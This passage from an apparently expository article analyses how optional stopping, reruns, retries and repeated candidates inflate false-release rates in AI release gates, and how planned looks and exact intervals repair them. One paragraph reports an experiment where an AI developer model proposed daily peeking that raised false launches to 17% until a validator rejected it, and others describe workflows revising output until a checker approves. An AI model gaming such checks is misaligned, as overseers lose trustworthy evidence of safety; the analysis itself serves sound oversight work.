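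To create a case with no true effect, they subtracted each configuration's average winnings from its results and pooled all the hands. They then simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries, drawing 5,000 hands for each at random from the pool, with replacement. For each entry, they calculated an ordinary 95% interval for the mean after every hand from the 30th onward and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. This produced false positives in 1,227 entries, or 61.35%, half of them within the first 59 hands.

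This error rate is higher than repeated looks alone would produce. In Pocock's table, 1,000 looks that begin with the first observation give an error of 53%. When Li and colleagues ended each entry at 1,000 hands, the monitor skipped the first 29 looks and still produced false claims in 51.4% of entries. On normally distributed data, skipping those looks would have lowered the error much further. The likely reason is that the ordinary interval is already unreliable for small samples of poker winnings, where a few very large pots can dominate both the mean and the estimated variance.

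The simulation also tested two confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed so that, with a stated probability, every one contains the true value. One of the two, the empirical-Bernstein sequence, has a guarantee that holds at every sample size if the user supplies a valid limit on payoff size. It produced no false claims in 2,000 entries of 5,000 hands. However, the limit for each entry came from the largest payoff in that same entry, including hands after the monitor had stopped. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a description of what happened, not as evidence of exact coverage.

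The other, the asymptotic sequence, is narrower, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. When used as the monitor, it produced false effects in 208 entries, or 10.4%, about twice its nominal 5%. A boundary of this form would keep the error within 5% on normal data with a known variance, so the excess again points to early variance estimates from a few unusual hands. In this example, replacing an ordinary interval with an asymptotic sequence removes most of the error, but a team cannot report the remaining error as 5%.

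Li and colleagues also rechecked the 1,227 false claims, calculating both sequences at the hand where the ordinary interval had first excluded zero. The empirical-Bernstein interval contained zero in every case and the asymptotic interval in all but one. When the monitor stops, the mean has usually only just passed 1.96 standard errors from zero. With the simulation's settings, the asymptotic interval extends about 4.9 standard errors to each side at hand 59 and 3.0 at hand 1,000, so it will almost never exclude zero at that point. This is consistent with the 10.4%, because the asymptotic sequence also makes false claims at other hands, which the recheck did not cover.

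For the same reason, the recheck rejects most true claims. A separate test, with 500 entries for each effect size, added a real advantage of 0.2 big blinds per hand (the big blind is poker's basic betting unit). The ordinary monitor claimed an effect in every entry, but the asymptotic interval confirmed only 7% of these claims at the point where the monitor stopped. When the asymptotic sequence continued under its own rule, it found the effect in all 500 entries, after a median of 173 hands. For an advantage of 0.1 big blinds, it found the effect in 81.2% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands. A failed recheck therefore means that the evidence is not yet sufficient, and more trials may provide enough.

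The 61.35% is not an estimate for leaderboards in general. Drawing hands one at a time removes any dependence between successive hands, and centring each configuration removes the differences between configurations. Li and colleagues state both limits. In a release gate, each trial also either fails or passes and is recorded as 0 or 1, so no single trial can distort the variance as a very large pot can.

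### What moves the error

We can change one feature of the running gate at a time and calculate the effect exactly. Except where the table shows otherwise, the gate uses the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound, the team looks after every trial up to trial 89, and the true failure rate is 10%.

| Version of the gate | False-release probability |
|---|---|
| As defined | 11.5% |
| One look, at trial 89 | 5.0% |
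| Two looks, at trials 29 and 61 | 7.9% |
| No release before trial 61 | 7.9% |
| Looks continue to trial 150 | 14.5% |
| True failure rate of 12% | 5.0% |
| True failure rate of 15% | 1.4% |
| Upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval | 5.4% |

**Number and spacing of looks.** Adding looks within the same stretch of data can raise the error but never lower it. Freuli and colleagues cite simulations in which many analyses with small steps between them inflated the error more than a few analyses with large steps. But for a fixed number of looks, wider spacing is worse. Two looks at trials 1,000 and 1,010 behave almost like one because they share nearly all their data. If the second look comes at trial 100,000 instead, the two are nearly independent, and a 5% error at each gives a total close to 9.75%. For a failure rate, the exact trial also matters, as the earlier comparison of a second look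 at trial 58 with one at trial 61 showed.

**Minimum sample before the first look.** If the team forbids any release before trial 61, the false-release probability by trial 89 falls from 11.5% to 7.9%, but a system with no failures has to wait for 61 trials instead of 29. A minimum sample does not bring the probability back to 5%, because the first permitted look, at trial 61, already contributes 4.9%, and the looks at trials 76 and 89 add the rest of the 7.9%.

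The total error rate keeps rising as more looks are allowed, though later looks add less and less. In the poker simulation, false claims rose from 51.4% of entries with a limit of 1,000 hands to 58.1% with 2,500 and 61.35% with 5,000.

**Distance of the true rate from the threshold.** Systems worse than the limit pass less often than systems at the limit, but peeking still raises their chances. By trial 89, a system with a true failure rate of 12% has a 5.0% chance of release, against 2.5% with a single look at trial 29. A team that runs this gate to trial 89 believes it has a 5% chance of releasing a system that fails 10% of the time, but it has that protection only against systems that fail at least 12% of the time. The difference may be tolerable if 10% was chosen as a round number, but if the limit came from a contract or a safety analysis, the gate doesn't enforce it.

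**One-sided or two-sided limits.** Most published tables count false findings in both directions. *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* gives the usual definitions: a two-sided rule stops when the absolute value of the test statistic reaches a limit, and a one-sided rule stops only when the statistic reaches a limit in the chosen direction. A release gate is one-sided, so Pocock's 19% for ten looks does not apply to it directly. About half of that error lies in each direction, so a gate that used only one end of the two-sided interval would have an error of nearly 10% after ten looks, compared with 2.5% after one.

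If the running gate uses the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, its false-release probability by trial 89 is 5.4%. Using this limit does not solve the problem, because the probability grows with every later release point and is close to the intended 5% only if testing stops near trial 89.

Stopping at a preset number of events, like stopping at a set precision, reduces the interval's coverage much less than the running gate does. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated events with a probability of one in a million and sampled until a preset number had occurred. The nominal 95% Wilson interval contained the true probability in 92.5% of runs in one setting and 94.6% in another, while the coverage of an exact interval stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 95%.

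## Where does optional stopping enter real release gates?

The gate in the running example repeatedly checks one growing record and stops at the first favourable result. Some real gates work this way, but teams also let results decide when to stop by repeating a failed test, submitting new versions until one passes, or letting an AI system revise its answer until a checker approves it. How much this raises the probability of a false release depends on whether the attempts share data and whether one good result is enough for release.

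### Canary releases

In a canary release, a company installs a software update on a small random share of devices before releasing it to all users. Lindon, who works at Netflix, described the practice in *ERCIM News* in 2026. Monitoring software compares measurements such as loading time on the updated devices with those on a control group that still runs the old version. It makes these comparisons as the data arrive and aborts the update if performance has got worse. Waiting for a fixed sample size would give bad software more time to do harm.

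Lindon concludes that a canary needs a test whose error rate holds under continuous monitoring. He considers designs with a few planned looks less suitable for such a stream of data, and favours e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid at any stopping time. One canary may also track hundreds of metrics. If each of 200 metrics had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would set off ten alarms on average. He therefore also recommends correcting for the number of metrics, using a method that allows any dependence between them.

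*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate looks. An update spreads in phases, from a few machines to the whole fleet. In each phase, the system waits a set time, then compares metrics with fixed limits or with a control group. If a check fails, most pipelines restore the previous version, and others pause until an engineer decides. The paper mentions no correction for the number of looks.

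False alarms were their largest operational burden. Over one year, they reduced the false positive rate across all services from 12.1% to 2.7%. They reported each check's record to its owner, let owners replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, and improved the default checks that most owners never change. These measures address badly chosen limits and noisy metrics, which are problems with any number of looks. The paper does not say whether the false positive rate is a share of all checks or only of failed ones, so neither figure can be compared with a test's 5% error level.

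### Early release and early rollback

In a phased rollout, one failed check stops the update. Suppose there are five phases, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless update then has a 22.6% chance of being rolled back. A harmful update that each check catches half the time has a 3.1% chance of passing all five. More looks make a rollback more likely for good and bad updates alike, whereas at the running gate they make a release more likely, because one pass at any look is enough.

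Suppose the team in the running example rolls a system back as soon as the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on its failure rate rises above 10%. Two failures in the first three trials trigger a rollback, as do three in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 20. A system with a true failure rate just under 10%, which meets the requirement, has a 9.1% chance of being rolled back by trial 20. For a system that fails 5% of the time, the chance is 1.4%.

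A team may reasonably tolerate false rollbacks more readily than false releases. After a false rollback, the old version keeps running, and the team can investigate and try again. A false release exposes users to a system that fails the requirement, and it ends the tests that might have revealed the mistake. Later monitoring may catch the problem, but rolling back cannot always repair the damage. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not reverse irreversible actions the agent has already taken.

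False alarms still do harm. At Meta, each one paused or reversed a deployment and lengthened the queue behind it, and engineers stopped investigating checks that failed too often. Bad releases can then get through, so a high false-alarm rate can eventually cause the more serious error as well. This is a good reason to control false alarms under continuous monitoring, as Lindon proposes.

However, limiting false alarms does not limit the chance of releasing a bad system. A canary test usually starts from the hypothesis that the update is harmless, so its 5% error level only limits alarms on harmless updates. A harmful update may raise no alarm because the canary was too small or too short. Under the rollback rule above, a system that fails 20% of the time, twice the limit, has a 54% chance of reaching trial 20 without a rollback. If the team then releases it because no alarm has occurred,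 the test provides no guarantee against a bad release, even if it is valid at every look. If the gate instead requires a failure rate below 10%, the system stays on hold until the data rule out higher rates.

### Reruns and extended tests

Engineers have some reason to distrust a single failed test. *AgentAssay* cites research finding that 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects come from tests that pass or fail at random with no change in the code. Rerunning the test is a natural response, but it gives a bad system another chance to pass.

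The false-release probability depends on whether a team keeps the first result after a failure. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 10% and the team plans 29 trials. Extending the test to 46 trials after a failure, and then to 61 if necessary, gives a false-release probability of 9.0%, as at the running gate. Discarding each failed run and starting again, for up to three runs of 29 trials, gives 13.5%. Restarting removes the early failures from the count, so the final report may show 29 trials without a failure and leave out the failed runs.

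Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula for how starting again raises the error rate. They study AI agents that use data to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, and that may decide differently on the same data. If one run wrongly rejects with probability *a*, an analyst who can run the agent up to *K* times, stopping when it rejects, may wrongly reject with probability as high as 1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*. They therefore allow only one binding run for each study.

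Retrying individual trials has a larger effect. If a test program repeats every failed trial once and records only the second result, a system that fails 30% of the time appears to fail 9% of the time, provided the repeats are independent. A wider interval would not correct this, because the program now measures how often the system fails twice in a row.

In live deployments, the equivalent is submitting the same change again after a rollback. KL and colleagues classify alarms as true or false partly by whether engineers attempted the same change again. If the checks catch a harmful change 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the change has a 49% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. So a successful second attempt is only weak evidence that the first alarm was false.

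A team can also extend a test because of the gate's own verdict. *AgentAssay* passes an agent if the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate reaches the threshold, and fails it if the upper end is below the threshold. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", meaning more evidence is needed. In a worked example with a threshold of 85% and an observed pass rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive at 50 and 100 trials and a pass at 200.

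The example compares sample sizes and does not prescribe an extension, but a team could easily follow it as a procedure. It would run 50 trials, then extend to 100 and then 200 if the result was still inconclusive. The agent would pass with at most two failures in 50 trials, eight in 100 or 20 in 200. If its true pass rate were just below 85%, the probability of wrongly passing it would be 1.4%, 2.7% and 2.5% for the three looks taken separately. For the whole procedure it would be 5.2%, about twice the highest of those probabilities.

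### New candidates until one passes

If a system fails its test and the team repairs it, the next test measures a different system with its own failure rate. If that test uses fresh trials and a sample size fixed in advance, it involves no optional stopping and its confidence interval is valid. But the more versions the team tests, the greater the risk that a bad one passes.

Sun and colleagues calculate this risk for AI analysts that developers keep updating. They call an update invalid if its error rate exceeds the permitted level. Suppose that every update is invalid and that each has a 5% chance of passing a check on new data. The probability that at least one of *G* updates passes is then

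$$1-(1-0.05)^G$$

which exceeds one half after 14 updates. With 99.5% confidence for each check, it takes 139 updates. This is a worst case, since some updates will normally be valid and others will be so far above the limit that they rarely pass.

Testing several new candidates adds more risk of a false release than taking the same number of new looks at one candidate, because tests of different candidates share no data. The two errors can also combine. If every candidate has a true failure rate of 10% and goes through the running gate with a last look at trial 89, the chance of at least one false release exceeds one half after six candidates.

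To limit the total risk, Sun and colleagues divide a fixed error budget among all future updates, giving update *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*². The shares have a finite sum, so the guarantee covers any number of updates. If we divide a 5% total false-release probability the same way among all candidates tested against the 10% failure-rate requirement, the first candidate needs 34 trials without a failure instead of 29. The tenth needs 77 and the fourteenth 84.

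Their procedure also prevents peeking within each check. The validator freezes the new version and simulates fresh datasets in which the hypothesis is true. It approves the version only if Clopper-Pearson-based upper bounds on its error rate are low enough in every simulated scenario. The number of datasets is set before each round, "because optional stopping would invalidate the exact bounds". Simulation makes large samples practical, but a team that has to run a slow or expensive AI system may not be able to collect as many. The guarantee also covers only the simulated conditions.

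In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer of an agent that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. It was told to launch effective features more often and earlier, without reducing safety. In one run, it proposed checking the results every day of a 14-day experiment, which raised the rate of false launches to 17%. After the validator rejected this update, the model proposed a rule that allowed early launches only for very small *p*-values and adjusted the threshold on day 14. The error rate of deployed versions reached 18.3% without validation but never exceeded 4.4% with it.

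Both the error budget and fresh data matter. Sun and colleagues also tried a fixed benchmark that every update had to pass. In an experiment on drug-equivalence studies, this benchmark allowed the deployment of a version with an error above 5% in 20% of runs. In the shopping-app experiment, it allowed no harmful updates because its fixed scenarios happened to cover them all.

Lonkar proposes a similar scheme for agents that modify themselves, in which each update gets a frozen candidate, a fresh sample and a share of the error. If developers use a test result to change the candidate, the changed version needs a new sample. The proposal has not been tried on a real agent, but it clearly separates the problem of testing many candidates from that of looking repeatedly at one. Dividing the error among candidates addresses only the first problem, so a team still can't inspect one candidate's sample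 repeatedly and stop when it looks good.

### Workflows that revise their own output

Some AI workflows make a release decision for every task. For example, a language model writes a program, a checker scores it, and the model revises the program until the score is high enough. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) analyzes when such a workflow should stop and release its answer.

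Cho and Sun define false release differently from the running example. They call a task infeasible if the model and checker together cannot produce a reliable solution to it, and a false release is any release on such a task. They aim to keep the probability of a false release at or below a chosen level α. A wrong answer on a feasible task does not count as a false release, although users would presumably care about it just as much. They acknowledge that the share of wrong answers among all released answers is the ultimate practical target, but they consider it hard to control directly.

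The obvious rule is to convert each score into a *p*-value that would be valid if the workflow stopped there, and to release the first answer whose *p*-value is at most α. Suppose that on an infeasible task, step *t* has at least a probability *c*ₜ of producing such a value, whatever happened before. Cho and Sun prove that

$$P(\text{release by step }T)\ge 1-\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big)$$

If every *c*ₜ is 5%, the probability of a false release within ten steps is at least 39%. If the sum of the *c*ₜ grows without limit, a false release is certain in the long run.

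The condition "whatever happened before" is essential. The running gate doesn't meet it, because a system with several early failures cannot pass at the next trial. A workflow that rewrites its answer at each step may meet it, since the checker scores each new version without counting earlier ones against it. Its risk then grows as it does for a series of new candidates. But if the model keeps returning the same wrong program with the same insufficient score, further steps add no risk.

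#### Comparing scores with earlier failures

A high score is weak evidence if wrong answers often achieve it. Cho and Sun therefore collect scores from wrong answers and keep only the higher ones as a reference pool. If the pool contains *n* scores and *k* of them are at least as high as the current score, the *p*-value is

$$p_t=\frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

Including every wrong answer would make the method too lenient. Many low scores from obviously bad programs would make a mediocre score look exceptional.

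The workflow combines the *p*-values from successive steps in an e-process and releases an answer when the accumulated evidence reaches 1/α. The guarantee requires that, on an infeasible task, the next score at every step be no more likely to be high than a score drawn at random from the pool, given everything that has happened so far.

#### The MBPP+ experiment

Cho and Sun tested the method on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote ten successive programs for each problem. The checker received the results of 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. The final evaluation included 148 problems with at least one correct program and 30 with none, which Cho and Sun treated as infeasible.

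They compared their method with three simpler rules. The entropy rule releases a program when the model's output is confident enough, and the stability rule releases it when the score is high and has stopped changing. The single-step rule uses the same *p*-values as their method but releases at the first one that is at most α.

| Rule | Releases on 30 infeasible problems | Releases on 148 feasible problems | Wrong programs among releases on feasible problems |
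|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% |
| Stability | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| Single step, α = 20% | 6.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| Single step, α = 10% or 5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 20% | 3.3% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 10% | 0% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 5% | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% |

The entropy and stability rules released many wrong programs, but neither was designed to meet a stated error level. The single-step rule stayed well within its 20% limit, so the experiment does not demonstrate the inflation described in the proposition. That rule released nothing at the stricter levels because 24 of the pool's 170 scores were perfect, so even a perfect score had a *p*-value of 25/171, or 14.6%. Accumulating evidence made releases possible at these levels, but the average wait was 6.3 steps at α = 10%.

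The sample of infeasible problems is small. At α = 20%, the single-step rule gives two false releases and the accumulated evidence gives one. With no false releases in 30 problems, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the false release rate is 9.5%, which supports the 10% level but is too high to confirm the 5% level.

One of Cho and Sun's examples also casts doubt on the assumption behind the guarantee. On a pattern-matching problem, all ten programs were wrong and each scored 0.967. The accumulated evidence reached 5.5, short of the 10 needed at α = 10%, and they present this as safe abstention. But the evidence was growing by about 19% per step. Without the ten-step limit, and with the same score at each further step, it would have passed 10 at step 14, and the workflow would have released a wrong program.

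About 21% of the scores in the pool were 0.967 or higher, so under the assumption, ten such scores in a row on an infeasible problem would have a probability of less than one in five million. The model much more likely kept making similar mistakes, so that each score largely repeated the last one. An e-process allows a workflow to stop at any time, but it requires a valid measure of the new evidence at each step. Cho and Sun show that small departures from the assumption weaken the guarantee gradually, by a factor that compounds with the number of steps, but a workflow that keeps repeating the same error departs from the assumption by a lot.

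### What published gates specify

Two published gates for AI agents differ in how much they specify about sample size and stopping. Neither comes from a frontier model developer, so they are not evidence of how frontier developers collect the failure rates they publish.

*AgentAssay* gives a formula for the sample size, a cap on the number of trials and a stopping rule, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the test compares how well two candidate pass rates explain the results. In the example, which uses rates of 90% and 80%, an agent passes by the framework's formula after 20 trials with no failures or 26 trials with one.

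This test allows a look after every trial, but its guarantee differs from the one the running gate needs. In the example, an agent with a 20% failure rate should pass at most 10% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 10% should pass at least 95% of the time, whereas the running gate is supposed to release that agent at most 5% of the time. The sequential test suits a team that wants to detect a clear decline, but passing it does not show that the failure rate is below 10%.

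After the sequential test ends the trials, the deployment procedure in *AgentAssay* compares the same results with a baseline, using a second test designed for a fixed sample size. The sequential test's guarantee does not cover this comparison. If a good streak ended the trials, the observed pass rate will be too high on average, and the comparison will be less likely to detect a decline.

The recommended cap of 30 trials per scenario limits repeated looks but also what the gate can establish. Even 30 trials without a failure give a 95% Wilson lower limit of 88.6%, too low to confirm a pass rate of 90%. For the comparison with a baseline, the framework's formula requires 106 trials of each version to detect a fall from 90% to 75% with 90% probability. A gate that follows both the cap and these statistical requirements will often return "inconclusive" and refer the decision to a person, who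 may be tempted to ask for more trials.

The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* has no statistical stopping rule. It runs a bank of test questions after every merge into the main code and promotes a build if five observed measures, such as the success rate, meet their thresholds. The sample size is the number of questions in the chosen bank, from 13 to 133. The decision rule sets no limit on repeated runs, and the study covers 38 runs over about 20 releases, or nearly two per release.

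This gate has no confidence interval to invalidate, but repeated runs still make a false release more likely. A build needs 11 successes in a 13-question run to reach the 80% threshold for task success. If the questions are independent, a build with a true success rate of 70% has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold in one run and a 36% chance of reaching it at least once in two runs. The study describes the 13-question runs as diagnostic, but both received the verdict "promote".

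## What can a gate with a few planned looks do?

The simplest repair is to choose the sample size in advance, act once, and keep the ordinary interval. For example, the plan that allows at most four failures in 89 trials has a false-release probability of 5.0%.

This plan needs few trials when a system is plainly bad, because the team can stop at the fifth failure. A system that fails half the time reaches its fifth failure after ten trials on average. The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps its coverage when the team stops this way. The fifth failure arrives by trial *n* exactly when the first *n* trials contain at least five failures, so the lower bound uses the right binomial probability, and the upper bound is higher than necessary.

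A clearly good system has to wait much longer for a decision. Even with no failures, it is not certain to pass until trial 85, when failing all four remaining trials would not prevent its release. A shorter plan gives an earlier answer but rejects more good systems. If the true failure rate is 2%, a plan that requires 29 trials without a failure releases the system 56% of the time, compared with 97% for the 89-trial plan.

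### Limits for five looks

A group sequential design allows earlier releases. The team plans a set number of looks and applies a stricter limit at each one, so the total error stays at the stated level. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, University of Washington course slides on clinical trials, gives the limits for several such designs. The table shows them for five equally spaced looks and a total one-sided error of 2.5%. For the first two designs, it gives the required distance from the threshold in standard errors, followed by the equivalent one-sided *p*-value. For a release gate, the *p*-value is the probability that a system with a 10% failure rate would have so few failures.

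| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.79%) | 4.56 (0.0003%) | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.79%) | 3.23 (0.06%) | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.79%) | 2.63 (0.42%) | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.79%) | 2.28 (1.13%) | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.41 (0.79%) | 2.04 (2.07%) | 2.1% |

Pocock's constant limit makes early decisions easier, but the final look then needs 2.41 standard errors, where a single planned test would need 1.96. In an example from the SISCER slides, a comparison of two treatments needs 165 patients per group without interim looks. With four looks, it needs 195 under Pocock-type limits and 168 under O'Brien-Fleming-type limits. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against using his own procedure.

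O'Brien and Fleming's limits are strict at early looks and looser at later ones, so a test tends to run to full length and stop early only if the results are overwhelming. In *Interim Analysis*, DeMets and Lan (1994) give a practical reason for caution at early looks: the first patients in a trial may not resemble the later ones. The first prompts in a test of an AI system may be unrepresentative too.

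The Haybittle-Peto design is the easiest to apply, but its limit drops abruptly at the final look. A system could narrowly fail to pass at the fourth look, do somewhat worse afterwards, and still pass at the fifth. O'Brien and Fleming's limits fall as steeply as possible without allowing this.

These limits are based on the normal distribution and can mislead when failures are rare. The O'Brien-Fleming design requires the failure count to be below its expected value by the same amount at every look. If a gate looks after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials, the count must be about 6.1 below the number expected at a 10% failure rate. Only six failures are expected in 60 trials, so the gate could not approve a release at the third look even if there had been no failures.

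The gate can instead compare exact binomial probabilities with the *p*-values in the table. A clean record at trial 60 has a probability of 0.18%, below the 0.42% allowed. The O'Brien-Fleming gate then releases a system with no failures at trial 60, at most two at trial 80, or at most three at trial 100. Pocock's limits are the same except at trial 80, where they allow only one failure. On this schedule, O'Brien-Fleming therefore passes every record that Pocock passes and has no disadvantage in early decisions. Its exact false-release probability is 1.4%, not the intended 2.5%, because failure counts must be whole numbers.

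### Spending the error as trials arrive

Fixed limits assume that the number of looks and the amount of data between them follow the plan. DeMets and Lan describe how this assumption failed in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which enrolled 3,837 patients and planned seven looks with O'Brien-Fleming limits. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early. But the board had met on calendar dates, so the number of deaths between looks varied. The design also had no limit for an extra meeting if the board had wanted one.

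Lan and DeMets responded by replacing the list of limits with a spending function. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned data collected so far. The function α\*(*t*) gives the total error that the design may have used by then, starting at 0 and reaching α when all the data are in. Two common choices produce limits similar to O'Brien-Fleming's and Pocock's:

$$\alpha^*_{OF}(t)=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right],\qquad \alpha^*_{P}(t)=\alpha\ln\big(1+(e-1)t\big)$$

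Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* with subscript α/2 is the value that leaves α/2 in its upper tail. At each look, the team sets the limit so that the probability of having crossed any limit so far equals α\*(*t*). SISCER works through a trial planned for 200 deaths, with a total one-sided error of 2.5% and looks after 58, 110 and 200 deaths. The first function permits a total error of 0.003% by the first look and 0.25% by the second, which gives limits of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97 standard errors at the three looks.

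For a failure rate, the limit at each look is the largest number of failures that keeps the exact error within α\*(*t*). Suppose a team plans 100 trials with a total error of 5% and uses the O'Brien-Fleming-type function. If the first look comes at trial 60, the function allows an error of 1.1%, so the release can pass only with no failures. If that look is delayed to trial 70, the function allows 1.9%, and the release can pass with one failure.

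Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used this approach. The trial stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, with *p* = 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125. Another 47 patients had already joined, and including them hardly changed the estimated effect.

### Exact error for a failure count

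*Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* notes that most existing sequential methods for a proportion rely on large-sample approximations. A computer can easily avoid them by carrying forward the probabilities of the runs that have not yet stopped, a recursive method that *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* credits to Schultz. Let *g*ₙ(*x*) be the probability that a run has reached trial *n* without a release and has *x* failures. One more trial either adds a failure or does not, so

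$$g_{n+1}(x)=(1-p)\,g_n(x)+p\,g_n(x-1)$$

The calculation starts with *g*₀(0) = 1. At each look, the program sums *g*ₙ(*x*) over all counts *x* that lead to a release, adds the total to the false-release probability, and sets those entries to zero. The remaining runs continue to the next trial. For the running gate, this gives the same 11.5% as counting the sequences by hand.

A team can check a gate's false-release probability by running this calculation only at a true failure rate of 10%, because worse systems pass less often. Checking an interval's coverage is harder, because the coverage must hold at every possible true rate and it jumps as that rate changes.

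### Dividing 5% among five release points

The running gate has five release points up to trial 89, one each for zero to four failures. We can repair it without special software by allowing each release point a 1% chance of error. The gate then compares the one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson upper bound with 10%, and it allows no release after the point for four failures.

Let *n*ₖ be the smallest sample size at which *k* failures put the 99% bound below 10%. At a true failure rate of 10%, a system has at most *k* failures in *n*ₖ trials with probability at most 1%, and at higher rates the probability is lower still. A false release requires at least one of these five events, so

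$$P(\text{false release})\le\sum_{k=0}^{4}P(X_{n_k}\le k)\le 5\times 1\%=5\%$$

The proof holds even if the five events are dependent. It also holds however often the team looks between the five sample sizes, because the bound can first fall below 10% only at one of those sizes.

A clean run must now last 44 trials instead of 29, and a run with one failure must last 64 instead of 46. The table also includes a less strict version with 2% per release point. The percentages are the chances that a system with a true failure rate of 10% is first released at each point.

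| Failures | Running gate, trials | 1% each, trials | First release here | 2% each, trials | First release here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 44 | 0.97% | 38 | 1.82% |
| 1 | 46 | 64 | 0.58% | 56 | 1.16% |
| 2 | 61 | 81 | 0.44% | 73 | 0.78% |
| 3 | 76 | 97 | 0.36% | 88 | 0.65% |
| 4 | 89 | 113 | 0.28% | 103 | 0.52% |
| **Total error** | **11.5%** | | **2.6%** | | **4.9%** |

The equal division is stricter than necessary because adding the five probabilities counts a run more than once if it meets the limit at more than one look. For example, 39% of the runs that are clean at trial 44 would also meet the limit at trial 64. The actual error is 2.6%, so nearly half of the permitted 5% goes unused.

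With the exact calculation, the gate can allow a 2% error at each look and still keep the total error at 4.9%. Pocock's limit for five looks and a 5% one-sided error is a little stricter, at 1.7%. That limit is calculated for a last look with five times as much data as the first. Here the ratio is 2.7, so the looks share more of their data.

For a system with a true failure rate of 2%, the version with 2% per point releases 95.7% of the time, after an average of 56 trials if we count every held run as 103. The single planned look releases 96.7% of the time but needs at least 85 trials. The version with 1% per point releases 93.9% of the time and takes 66 trials on average. If trials need little computing or review time, the simplicity of the single look is a strong reason to choose it. If each trial takes hours of computing or expert review, running about 30 fewer trials on a good system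 probably justifies the extra planning.

### The interval to report after an early release

A valid stopping rule does not make the ordinary interval valid. Suppose a team uses the version with 2% per point but reports the ordinary 95% upper bound when it releases a system. A system with a true failure rate of 8.7% meets the requirement, so releasing it is correct, and the gate does so 9.7% of the time. But the ordinary bound is below 8.7% for all five possible release records, so the reported bound is too low in 9.7% of runs, almost twice the stated 5%.

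Jennison and Turnbull (1983), in *Confidence intervals for a binomial parameter following a multistage test*, constructed exact confidence limits for tests with planned looks. They tabulated these limits for three-stage medical trials and for MIL-STD 105D, a US military standard for accepting batches of goods from samples. Their method works like Clopper-Pearson but calculates probabilities under the stopping rule. This requires ranking results that have different sample sizes. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, describe the usual stage-wise ranking, which treats an earlier stop for good results as stronger evidence than a later one.

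When a system passes the gate, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is the rate that would give it a 5% chance of passing at that look or earlier. If it passes after 38 clean trials, the ordinary and exact bounds are both 7.6%, because no earlier release was possible. After one failure in 56 trials, the ordinary bound is 8.2% and the exact bound is 8.9%. After four failures in 103 trials, the ordinary bound is 8.7% and the exact bound is 9.98%. This last system has only just met the requirement, although the ordinary bound makes its margin look comfortable.

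The choice of ranking can affect the answer. Porcher and Desseaux describe a cancer trial that stops after 24 patients if at most eight respond to treatment, and otherwise continues to 63. Seven responses in 24 patients ranks above 18 in 63 by response rate, which is slightly higher, but below it by stage, because the second trial did well enough to continue. The gate's five release points have the same order under both rankings, so a team doesn't have to choose between them. For other designs, Lloyd's *Exact Confidence Limits after a Sequential Trial* provides software that compares four rankings.

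Exact limits tend to be wide. In the two-stage designs that Porcher and Desseaux examined, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals never fell below 90% and was often two or three points higher. A less conservative version came closer to 90% on average but sometimes fell below it, so it would be a poor choice for a safety limit.

Repeated confidence intervals are an alternative that doesn't depend on the stopping rule. SAS's *The SEQTEST Procedure* defines them as a sequence of intervals that maintains a simultaneous coverage probability over all the planned looks. The 99% bounds at trials 44, 64, 81, 97 and 113 have this property because the chance that any of the five is too low is at most 5%, whatever the true rate. The team can therefore report the latest bound even if it ignores the gate and continues. The exact calculation for the 2% version doesn't establish simultaneous coverage, since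 it covers only false releases at the 10% threshold.

An adjusted interval's stated coverage applies to all runs together, and coverage among the runs that stop early can differ. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (2024) simulated a two-stage clinical trial that stopped early 31% of the time. Among the early stops, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true treatment effect less than 91% of the time, an exact interval 93%, and a repeated interval 99.5%. The ordinary interval's coverage was 96.2% among trials that continued, so its coverage over all trials was close to 95%. At a release gate, the difference between coverage among early stops and overall coverage can be much larger. If the true failure rate is 10%, every release has an ordinary or exact bound below the true rate.

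### Unplanned looks

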